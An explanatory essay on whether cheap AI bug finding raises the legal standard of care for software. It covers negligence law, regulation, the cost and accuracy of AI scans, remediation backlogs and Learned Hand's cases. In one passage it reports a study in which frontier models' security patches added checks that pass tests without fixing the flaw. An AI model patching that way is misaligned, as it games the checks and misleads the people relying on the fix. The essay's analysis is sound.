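# Will widely available AI bug finding raise the legal standard of care for software?

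## How the law judges whether software is secure enough

The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of a person or company, and falling below it is a breach. For computer systems, many US statutes use the phrase "reasonable security", which judges and regulators apply to each company's circumstances without a fixed list of measures. What counts as reasonable can change when better precautions become available. Since 2026, AI models have found software vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone make a program do what it should not) in numbers that human experts never reached, and similar tools are becoming available to ordinary companies. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, warns that private plaintiffs in the United States may cite such tools as evidence of what "reasonable" now means. The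 strength of that argument depends on whom they sue and under which law.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A bug is an error that makes software behave in a way its developer did not expect. If a receptionist types O'Brien into the patient search box of a clinic's appointment system and the apostrophe produces an error message, the system has a bug. The bug is also a vulnerability if a stranger can type a database command into the same box and get back every patient's record. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, uses a similar database example and defines a vulnerability as a bug that a malicious person could use to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

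The stranger's command is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A patch is corrected code from the vendor, the company that supplies the software, and it protects the clinic only once someone installs it. Sometimes an attacker exploits a vulnerability before a patch exists. When defenders have had zero days to prepare, this is called a zero-day attack. NIST's *Zero Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software.

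Musser points out that some bugs are dangerous only in certain configurations, or become dangerous only once somebody works out how to exploit them. If a vendor logged a bug years ago and left it unfixed because it seemed harmless, a tool that is good at devising exploits can therefore turn it into a vulnerability that the vendor arguably knew about.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the general legal claim for harm done through carelessness. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must prove: a duty requiring the defendant to meet a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. The Supreme Court of Canada's version, which the UBC Wiki reproduces, is similar but specifies that the breach must have caused the damage "in fact and in law", meaning that the breach must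 have made a difference and the damage must not be too remote a consequence of it.

Arizona's wording also puts the phrase "standard of care" in the duty element, which makes duty and breach easy to confuse. Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care at all, towards this plaintiff and against this kind of harm. Breach concerns how much care was required and whether the defendant took it. Musser notes that in American courts a judge ordinarily decides duty as a matter of law, while a jury can decide whether the defendant's conduct lacked reasonable care. The argument that cheap AI tools have raised the standard of care concerns breach, so it does not help a plaintiff who has already lost on duty, as happens under the economic loss rule, a US doctrine that often bars negligence claims for purely financial harm.

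Suppose thieves copy the clinic's records through the search box and a patient sues the clinic. The court asks whether a clinic has a duty to protect its patients against data theft by strangers. It also asks whether this clinic breached that duty, which depends on whether a reasonable clinic would have installed the patch before the theft. The patient must also show that the patch would have stopped this theft, and that the theft caused harm for which a court can award damages.

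A court can dismiss a case for lack of causation or damage before it examines the defendant's security. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) describes one such ruling. The criminal group Cl0p began attacking MOVEit, a file-transfer tool made by Progress Software, in May 2023, but did not disclose the stolen data until 15 August. In February 2026 Judge Allison Burroughs dismissed every suit filed before that date, including those against a credit union and an annuity company, because the plaintiffs could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach.

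A software vulnerability can impose costs even if no one exploits it. In 2021 researchers discovered a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component then used on as many as 93% of cloud servers, and one US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Musser likens such costs to the cost of repairing a product, which buyers generally bear unless the seller has promised otherwise. If AI tools find many more vulnerabilities, these costs will rise too, and negligence law mostly leaves them with whoever incurs them.

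### Fault, defects, regulation and promises

Negligence depends on fault, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Musser compares two incidents that each caused losses of roughly $10 billion. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, apparently rushed and untested, that disabled their computers. Commentators largely agree that CrowdStrike cut corners and that Linkos Group almost certainly could not have kept out such a capable attacker, so CrowdStrike is far more culpable under a fault standard.

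Under strict product liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies that principle to software, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. "Strict" is also slightly misleading for design flaws in the United States, since the plaintiff has to point to a "reasonable alternative design" that would have avoided the harm. Musser argues that for software this requirement would become an inquiry into the developer's process, much like negligence. Still, a negligence plaintiff would use an AI scan to show that the vendor should have looked for the flaw, while a product liability plaintiff would use it to help show that the flaw was there and that the vendor could feasibly have shipped a version without it.

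Regulatory duties apply whether or not anyone has suffered a loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, against companies with unreasonably weak security. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires everyone who processes personal data to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. The NIS2 directive covers organisations that the EU classes as essential or important, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital elements.

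A word like "appropriate" is as flexible as "reasonable" in negligence law, so a regulator can expect more as tools improve. Other duties set fixed deadlines, such as the GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting a breach, which better scanners do not shorten. Victims may get nothing when these duties are enforced. Musser observes that enforcement by the FTC and the US securities regulator penalises the company but does not compensate the people it injured. California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a partial exception. When a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes unencrypted personal information, each affected consumer can claim $100 to $750 per incident. For a breach affecting 100,000 people, the total would be $10 million to $75 million.

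The parties to a contract set their own standard. If the vendor promised the clinic a yearly scan and skipped it, the vendor broke the contract, regardless of what a careful vendor would have done. But vendors seldom make such promises. Musser reports that software licences routinely disclaim warranties and cap liability, and that US courts routinely enforce those terms. Companies that sell to the US government can also face liability under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government, if they make false statements to it about security.

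### Vendor, operator and volunteer

In a fuller version of the clinic example, a volunteer wrote the code behind the search box and published it as a free component. A vendor built the component into its appointment system and sold the system to the clinic. The vendor issued a patch for the flaw on 1 March. On 20 March, thieves used the flaw to copy the clinic's records.

For the vendor, the issues are whether its development and testing should have caught the flaw before the sale, even in a borrowed component, and how quickly it produced a patch once it knew. The vendor has the code, so it has little excuse for not searching it for flaws if a search is cheap.

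The clinic is the operator, the organisation that runs the software. It wrote none of the code and may not be able to read it. A court would ask what the clinic did in the 19 days between the patch and the theft, and perhaps why one search box could reach every record. If the theft had happened on 20 February, before the patch was released, the clinic would have had nothing to install. The court would then consider only how well the clinic had limited the damage an intruder could do and how soon it noticed the intrusion.

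It is less clear what the law could require of the volunteer. Musser describes open-source software as code that anyone may use free of charge under a broad licence, with no direct or indirect contract between developer and user. The volunteer sold nothing and made the clinic no promise. People who want to reform software liability disagree about whether such developers should owe any duty in tort. A claim against the volunteer would probably fail for lack of a duty, before a jury considered whether a careful hobbyist would run an AI scanner.

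One breach can bring a software vendor and the companies that use its product into the same litigation. Grande (2025), in *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, reported that a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed negligence claims to proceed against Progress Software and four test groups of companies that used its tool. The ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove their case, but it does not establish that any of the companies was careless.

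More parties can face legal claims when AI tools do the fixing. Security Boulevard's *Whack a Mole on Steroids* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that correctly identifies a vulnerability, then installs a patch that corrupts databases or disables medical devices. Besides the software vendor and the company using the tool, the commentary lists the AI vendor, the outside security provider, the chief information security officer and the board as possible defendants. It describes the question of who would be liable as "largely undefined".

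### What it would mean for the standard to rise

The claim that AI bug finding will raise the standard of care could mean that companies must use AI to look for flaws, that they must fix flaws faster, or that they will pay more often when something goes wrong. Any one of these could happen without the others.

If companies had to look for flaws, they could plead ignorance of fewer of them. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court treats a defendant as knowing what it should have found out. If a reasonable vendor would have run an AI scan, and the scan would have exposed the search-box flaw, the clinic's vendor could be in breach even if it had never heard of the flaw. But running the scan would not fully protect the vendor either. Security Boulevard predicts that plaintiffs' lawyers will ask whether reliance on autonomous AI scanning "was itself negligent", and that regulators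 will ask whether a company can claim reasonable security after handing critical work to a system it cannot fully audit or explain.

The law could come to expect faster repair without requiring anyone to search for flaws. If attackers use AI to exploit flaws within days, the clinic's 19 days may look slow, even though nobody thinks a clinic should be scanning source code. Simon and colleagues go further, writing that patch cycles "measured in weeks, rather than minutes" are unlikely to satisfy regulators, customers and business partners. Their memorandum is also advertising for the firm, and "minutes" is hard to take literally because operators have good reason to test a patch before they install it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Still, it is plausible that operators will be expected to patch faster than they do now.

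In practice, a search can also find many more flaws than get fixed. By 22 May 2026, according to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had identified an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which 97 had a confirmed fix. A company that searches but doesn't repair what it finds has met a requirement to look, but its list of confirmed, unfixed flaws may leave it worse placed than before under a requirement to fix.

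Whether a vendor pays damages depends on every element of the claim, not just the standard of care. Even if a court decided that careful vendors scan their code with AI, a vendor that could rely on the economic loss rule and a well-drafted disclaimer would pay no more than it does today. Payments could also rise while the standard of care stays the same, because AI-equipped attackers cause more breaches or because legislators extend strict liability. A run of large settlements would therefore be weak evidence that the standard of care had risen.

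The main legal routes differ in whom they reach and who can use them:

| Route | Usual defendant | Test | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Vendor or operator | Did the defendant owe a duty, fail to take reasonable care and so cause damage? | The injured person or business |
| Strict product liability, including the EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Did a defect in the product cause the injury? | The injured person |
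| FTC Act, Section 5 | Vendor or operator | Was the security failure an unfair or deceptive practice? | The FTC |
| CCPA claim over a data breach | Business holding the data | Did a lack of reasonable security expose unencrypted personal information? | Affected consumers |
| GDPR | Organisation processing personal data | Were its security measures appropriate? | Data protection authorities; individuals can claim compensation |
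| NIS2 and DORA | Essential or important organisations; financial firms | Did the organisation manage its cyber risk and report incidents as required? | National and financial supervisors |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Was the product free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, and did the maker fix later ones without delay? | Market surveillance authorities |
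| Contract | Whoever made the promise | Did that party do what it promised? | The other party |
| False Claims Act | Company selling to the US government | Did it knowingly make a false claim, for instance about its security? | The Justice Department and whistleblowers |

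## What AI bug finding costs, finds and leaves unfixed

A plaintiff who argues that a vendor should have searched its code with AI must show what the search would have cost and that it would probably have found the flaw. If the vendor did search, the dispute is about how quickly it could have fixed what it found. Most of the public evidence on these points comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and sells such searches, and from critics who have rechecked its figures.

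### How a search works

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff used the model to look for bugs in open-source programs. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while a file that handles logins might score 5. The staff then run many copies of the model, each on a different file, starting with the highest-scoring files.

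Each copy of the model gets little more than a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to check, often several times. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw. Another copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and matters to more than a handful of users. For the clinic's appointment system, the model would probably give a high score to the file behind the search box. It would then test whether text typed there could reach the database as a command, using a test copy of the system with invented patients.

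Some tools also propose a patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a scanner for business customers. For each finding, the scanner gives the type of weakness, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch.

Starting a search takes little expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A small vendor would therefore struggle to argue that it had nobody qualified to run a search, but it would still need someone able to judge the results and fix the code.

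### What the searches cost and found

One of Anthropic's searches covered OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine over a network. The fair figure is the cost of the whole search, some hundreds of dollars per finding, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A plaintiff's lawyer will be tempted to quote only the cost of the run that found the 27-year-old flaw, which was less than $50.

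Another search covered FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Several hundred runs, costing roughly $10,000 in total, exposed a vulnerability that had been in the code since 2010. Researchers had already tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and check for crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. Both prices cover only the model's work and exclude the cost of having people confirm and repair flaws and retest the software.

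Anthropic did not at first release the model to the public, but let about 50 organisations use it to search their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

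The number of flaws found depends on spending as well as on the model, so the Firefox comparison may overstate the new model's advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group, tried to separate the two effects. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large software organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had come with up to $100 million in free usage, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear and that the model's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better.

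There is some evidence that less capable models can do part of the work. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a publicised flaw is easier than finding an unknown one among thousands of files, so this does not show that a small model could replace Mythos Preview. There is similar evidence from curl, a free data-transfer tool. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview searched the code and found one minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found flaws at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had.

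The gain was much clearer in writing exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend across about fifteen benchmarks. In one of Anthropic's own tests, on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181.

If older and cheaper models could find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, a vendor cannot excuse itself merely by showing that it lacked access to that model. The improvement in exploit writing matters more to operators such as the clinic than to vendors, because attackers with similar models could sooner exploit a flaw that the vendor has patched but the clinic has not.

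### Who can run a search in December 2026

Anthropic limits direct use of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to organisations it has vetted. In October it merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Public models come with safeguards. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 broadly available but blocks it from cyber work that could help an attacker as much as a defender. It relaxes the blocks on some other models for verified professionals. But the company wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

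For an ordinary software vendor, a commercial scanner is the easier option. Since 21 August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive findings and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic bills the scans as standard token usage (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes) with no separate fee, so the cost depends mostly on how much code the customer scans and how often.

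Customers can use Claude Security only on code they own, so the clinic's vendor could use it on the appointment system, but the clinic, which only licenses the system, could not. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that operators already use, for instance to detect intrusions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Users pay for hardware instead of tokens, and no provider can refuse their requests. These models are therefore the hardest tools to keep from attackers, and a vendor can use them without sending its code to another company. AISLE's claim suggests they are useful for finding flaws, but it includes no price or success rate for searching a whole product.

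Some open-source projects can get free scans. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which periodically searches the code of projects that sign up. The service's page, *OSS Scanner* (2026), limits it to established projects with a critical role in security or infrastructure, so the volunteer who wrote the clinic's search component might not qualify.

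### False alarms and the work of confirming

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals from its searches of open-source software on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

That rate is less impressive than it looks. It covers only about a sixth of the candidates, and that sample isn't random because Anthropic prioritizes findings that seem serious. Anthropic also defines success generously, counting a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainers do not intend to fix it (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

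Maintainers sometimes judge AI findings more harshly. In May, Mythos Preview produced five findings about curl. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) classifies three as false alarms, one as an ordinary bug and one as a vulnerability. Garrity also wrote *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. It reviews a later batch of 34 published reports to curl. The maintainers had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities, not yet decided on nine and rejected 19, about three quarters of those they had decided.

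Curl is an extreme case because few programs have had so many security audits, and its easy flaws were fixed long ago. VulnCheck also links the later reports to OSS Scanner, which sends its findings without human review. Cloudflare's team, by contrast, judged the model's false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. A company scanning its own neglected code for the first time will probably get results closer to Cloudflare's, but budgeting on 94% would be rash.

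Results also depend on the type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An automatic checker can detect these reliably, and when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 such bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all were real. No such checker can determine whether a receptionist should be able to open a psychiatrist's notes, because the answer depends on the clinic's rules. Most of the published results also concern well-known programs whose code the model could read and run in a container. These results are a weak guide to how the model would perform on a hospital scanner's control software or a bank's forty-year-old payment system, where a tester may struggle even to set up a working copy.

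Claude also tends to overrate severity. As of the May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to deserve one of those ratings. Among flaws that maintainers had also graded, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A company that fixes flaws in the order of the scanner's ratings may therefore spend its first weeks on less serious ones.

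People have to review the findings, and there are not enough of them to do it. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate bugs but had reviewed only about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked it in May to slow down its reports because they needed time to write patches. OSS Scanner lets willing projects receive findings sooner, but they have to check the findings themselves. Nearly 5,000 unchecked reports had gone to projects that asked for them, according to *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison of VulnCheck's and Anthropic's figures by the German trade site KIberblick. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because its maintainers faced an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

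In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund provides Claude usage credits, which can help with checking and patching but cannot be used to pay volunteers for their time.

KIberblick runs a much smaller search than Anthropic's. It checks each flaw before reporting it and includes a reproducible demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported to 15 projects. Its smaller size lets it give each project far more attention than Anthropic can, but the result suggests that many maintainers will fix flaws if someone else checks them first.

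### Remediation coverage

Remediation means removing a flaw from the software, as distinct from finding it or limiting its effects. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, uses remediation coverage to measure how far a company has got:

**remediation coverage = vulnerabilities fixed ÷ vulnerabilities identified**

Under Sistany's counting rules, a vulnerability is identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to a particular release, so raw scanner output does not count. It is fixed only when the shipped product no longer contains it, so blocking the known way of attacking it does not count as a fix.

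Suppose the clinic's vendor confirms 40 vulnerabilities before a release. It fixes 30, blocks the known attacks on two and does nothing about the other eight. Its coverage is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and it ships with ten known-unfixed flaws, meaning flaws it has confirmed and recorded but not fixed. If the vendor had never run the scanner that found those eight, its coverage would be 30 ÷ 32, or 94%, but customers would get the same software. Sistany therefore wants companies to publish the scope and settings of their scans alongside their coverage. Without those details, a buyer or a court cannot tell how carefully a vendor looked.

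Companies tend to do the cheap repairs first, which leaves flaws in a product's basic design unfixed. Sistany argues that these are often the flaws attackers value most, though he concedes that some memory errors are both cheap to fix and very useful to an attacker. A company's list of unfixed flaws becomes valuable to a thief, and it can matter in court because it records what the company knew.

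### What the Glasswing counts leave out

The Skadden memorandum's comparison of 97 confirmed fixes with an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities does not show that maintainers had fixed fewer than 2%, because the two numbers, both from May, measure different things. The 6,202 were Mythos Preview's own estimate of the high- and critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers had examined only 1,752 of them. The 97 fixes were for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the total that corresponds to those fixes on a security mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects. Anthropic estimated that 530 of the vulnerabilities it had reported were of high or critical severity, and 75 of those had patches.

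| What the count covers | Fixed | Out of | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 75 | 530 | 14% |
| Flaws of all severities reported by 22 May | 97 | 1,596 | 6% |
| Flaws of all severities reported by 2 November | 629 | 5,087 | 12% |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November that maintainers had received | 217 | 5,083 | 4% |

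In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Many reports were recent, and software companies by convention allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded. The first reason is now weaker. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws fixed doubled, but seven in eight still had no known patch. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws.

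The last row of the table comes from VulnCheck's November review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger: 217 entries marked fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck got 0.6% by dividing the 217 by all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair to maintainers because it includes candidates that nobody had reported to them.

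According to KIberblick, Anthropic's total is 629 and VulnCheck's is 217 because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, whereas VulnCheck counts only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The gap grew between early September and early November, when Anthropic's total rose from 421 to 629 but VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's total is probably the better guide to how many flaws have patches, and the ledger is better evidence of how slowly Anthropic updates its records.

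Anthropic uses the ledger's "duplicate" label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so those 1,654 entries mostly show double counting. VulnCheck instead took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. That does happen, as Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The 12% figure is a rough measure of coverage. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without the usual outside review and may include false alarms, so the share of real flaws fixed could be higher. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Counting these as identified would lower the figure, although their maintainers do not yet know about them.

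The open-source totals also leave out what Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Companies that own their code seem to move faster. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security. It did not say how many they had found, so the share they patched is unknown. Still, a commercial vendor with paid engineers is more like Mozilla than like an overworked volunteer, so the open-source figures would be a weak excuse for its own delay.

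### Whether AI can do the repairs

The backlog would shrink if AI could repair flaws as cheaply as it finds them. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. A plausible patch stops the known attack and passes the existing tests, but it may not remove the flaw.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet applied a stricter test in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and how freely the models could explore the code. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that let the patch pass the tests without fixing the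 underlying cause. The results don't show how the models would do on routine flaws, and newer models may do better. But a vendor that ships such patches without expert review could introduce a new flaw.

Writing the patch may not be the slowest step. A vendor also has to check what else the change affects, adapt it to older versions that customers still use, schedule a release and persuade customers to upgrade. Sistany argues that these steps account for most of the expense, though he knows of no published cost breakdown that would show whether he is right.

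### Patches that operators do not install

Operators were falling behind on fixing known flaws before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as summarised by Sistany, covers flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Operators usually fix a flaw by installing the vendor's patch, so these figures mainly measure whether operators install patches, rather than whether vendors produce them.

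The operators worked as fast as before but closed a smaller share of the flaws. The security company Qualys, which contributed to the report, found that the workload from these flaws grew by 78%, while the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days for those that teams did close. The clinic's 19 days without a patch look ordinary against a median of 43 days.

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard register of known flaws, to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. An operator can fairly use such numbers to argue for patching selectively, starting with flaws that attackers already use or that expose its most sensitive systems. This argument is limited because the count covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and many of the flaws became public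 only months ago. Few attackers in that period also had a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

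## When a new safety tool becomes part of reasonable care

Long before AI could scan code, courts were deciding whether a careful defendant would have used a new safety device. The best-known American cases involve a barge, two tugboats and an eye test. A plaintiff who argues that a vendor should have run an AI scan would rely on these cases, unless another doctrine defeated the claim before the court considered breach.

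### Weighing a precaution against the risk

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men working from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it broke loose along with five other barges. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank.

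In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York considered whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave her unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is a breach when

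**B < P × L**

The court made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking because the owner should have had a bargee aboard. The owner recovered in full for the hole, because the men from the tug would have ignored a bargee's protests about the lines.

Although the formula is famous, Hand held only that a barge in a crowded wartime harbour needed someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether it needed someone at night. He also stressed that the risk varies with place and time, rising when a storm threatens, for instance. Similarly, a flaw in a search box justifies more expense if anyone on the internet can reach it than if it is on a computer with no network connection.

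A bug scanner is comparable to the missing bargee, whose job that afternoon would have been to notice a leak. Noticing it would have saved the barge only because tugs with pumps were close by. Likewise, a scan prevents harm only if someone fixes the bugs it finds or at least limits the damage.

Hand's formula works most simply for a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce it, so the comparison becomes

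**B < ΔP × L**

where ΔP is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss. B and ΔP have to cover the same period, such as a year. L includes other people's losses, so a vendor that counts only its own lost sales, and leaves out the patients whose records thieves might copy, will set it too low.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a software vendor faces a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cause $80 million of harm. Scanning its code with AI and sorting the real flaws from the false alarms would cost $300,000 a year. Fixing everything the scan found would cost another $300,000. Together, these steps would cut the yearly chance of a breach to 1%.

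The benefit is 1% of $80 million, or $800,000 a year, and the cost is $600,000. A vendor that does nothing therefore fails the test.

If the vendor's engineers would fix only a third of the flaws, the benefit falls to about $267,000. The cost falls only to $400,000, because the vendor pays for the whole scan however few flaws it repairs. A vendor that never scanned might argue in its defence that it would have fixed too few flaws to make the scan worthwhile.

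That defence is weak because, once the vendor has paid for the scan, fixing the other two thirds would cost $200,000 and save about $533,000.

| Step | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and fix everything | $600,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Scan and fix only a third | $400,000 | $267,000 | No |
| Fix the rest after scanning | $200,000 | $533,000 | Yes |

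The fault now lies in failing to fix flaws rather than in failing to look for them. With these figures, a scanning programme pays for itself only if the vendor fixes more than 60% of the flaws it finds. If the vendor fixed only 12%, the share of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported that had known fixes by November 2026, it would spend $336,000 for a benefit of $96,000.

All this assumes, probably wrongly, that the benefit is proportional to the share of flaws fixed and that every repair costs the same. If the worst third of the flaws carried 80% of the risk, fixing that third would bring a benefit of $640,000 for $400,000. Fixing the rest would then cost $200,000 and save only $160,000, so the vendor could reasonably stop. A vendor that began with the cheapest repairs might leave most of the risk in the product. In a lawsuit, a vendor's reasons for the order of its repairs could matter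 more than the percentage it completed.

Sometimes shielding a flawed system is a better precaution than repairing it. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay from April 2026, points out that owners rarely update industrial equipment and connected appliances and sometimes cannot modify them. It recommends keeping such systems behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. If the firewall removes most of the risk at a fraction of the cost of replacing the equipment, an operator can leave a known flaw in place and still have taken reasonable care.

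No court will have figures this precise. The parties would probably agree on the price of a scan but dispute ΔP, since nobody can observe how many breaches a scan would have prevented. The formula is still useful because it separates the cost of finding bugs from the cost of fixing them, a distinction that a general appeal to "reasonable security" can obscure.

### The tugs without working radios

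In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The evening's radio forecast had warned of strong winds, but neither tug received it because the only radios aboard, which belonged to the masters, did not work.

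The tugs' owner argued in effect that it had done what other owners did, since only one line supplied its tugs with radios. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) rejected this defence. A suitable radio was cheap, "reasonably reliable if kept up", and gave a tug warnings it could not get any other way. Hand held that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a new device, and that the courts must ultimately decide what care required.

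Hand also reasoned more narrowly that the industry had no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. He thought the court could therefore say that those who had found radios necessary were right. A plaintiff suing over an unscanned program could similarly point to Mozilla and Cloudflare, which had searched their own code with AI by May 2026. But both had early access to a restricted model and far more engineers than the clinic's vendor. Their example would carry more weight against a large software company than against a small one, and it would carry more weight in December than in May.

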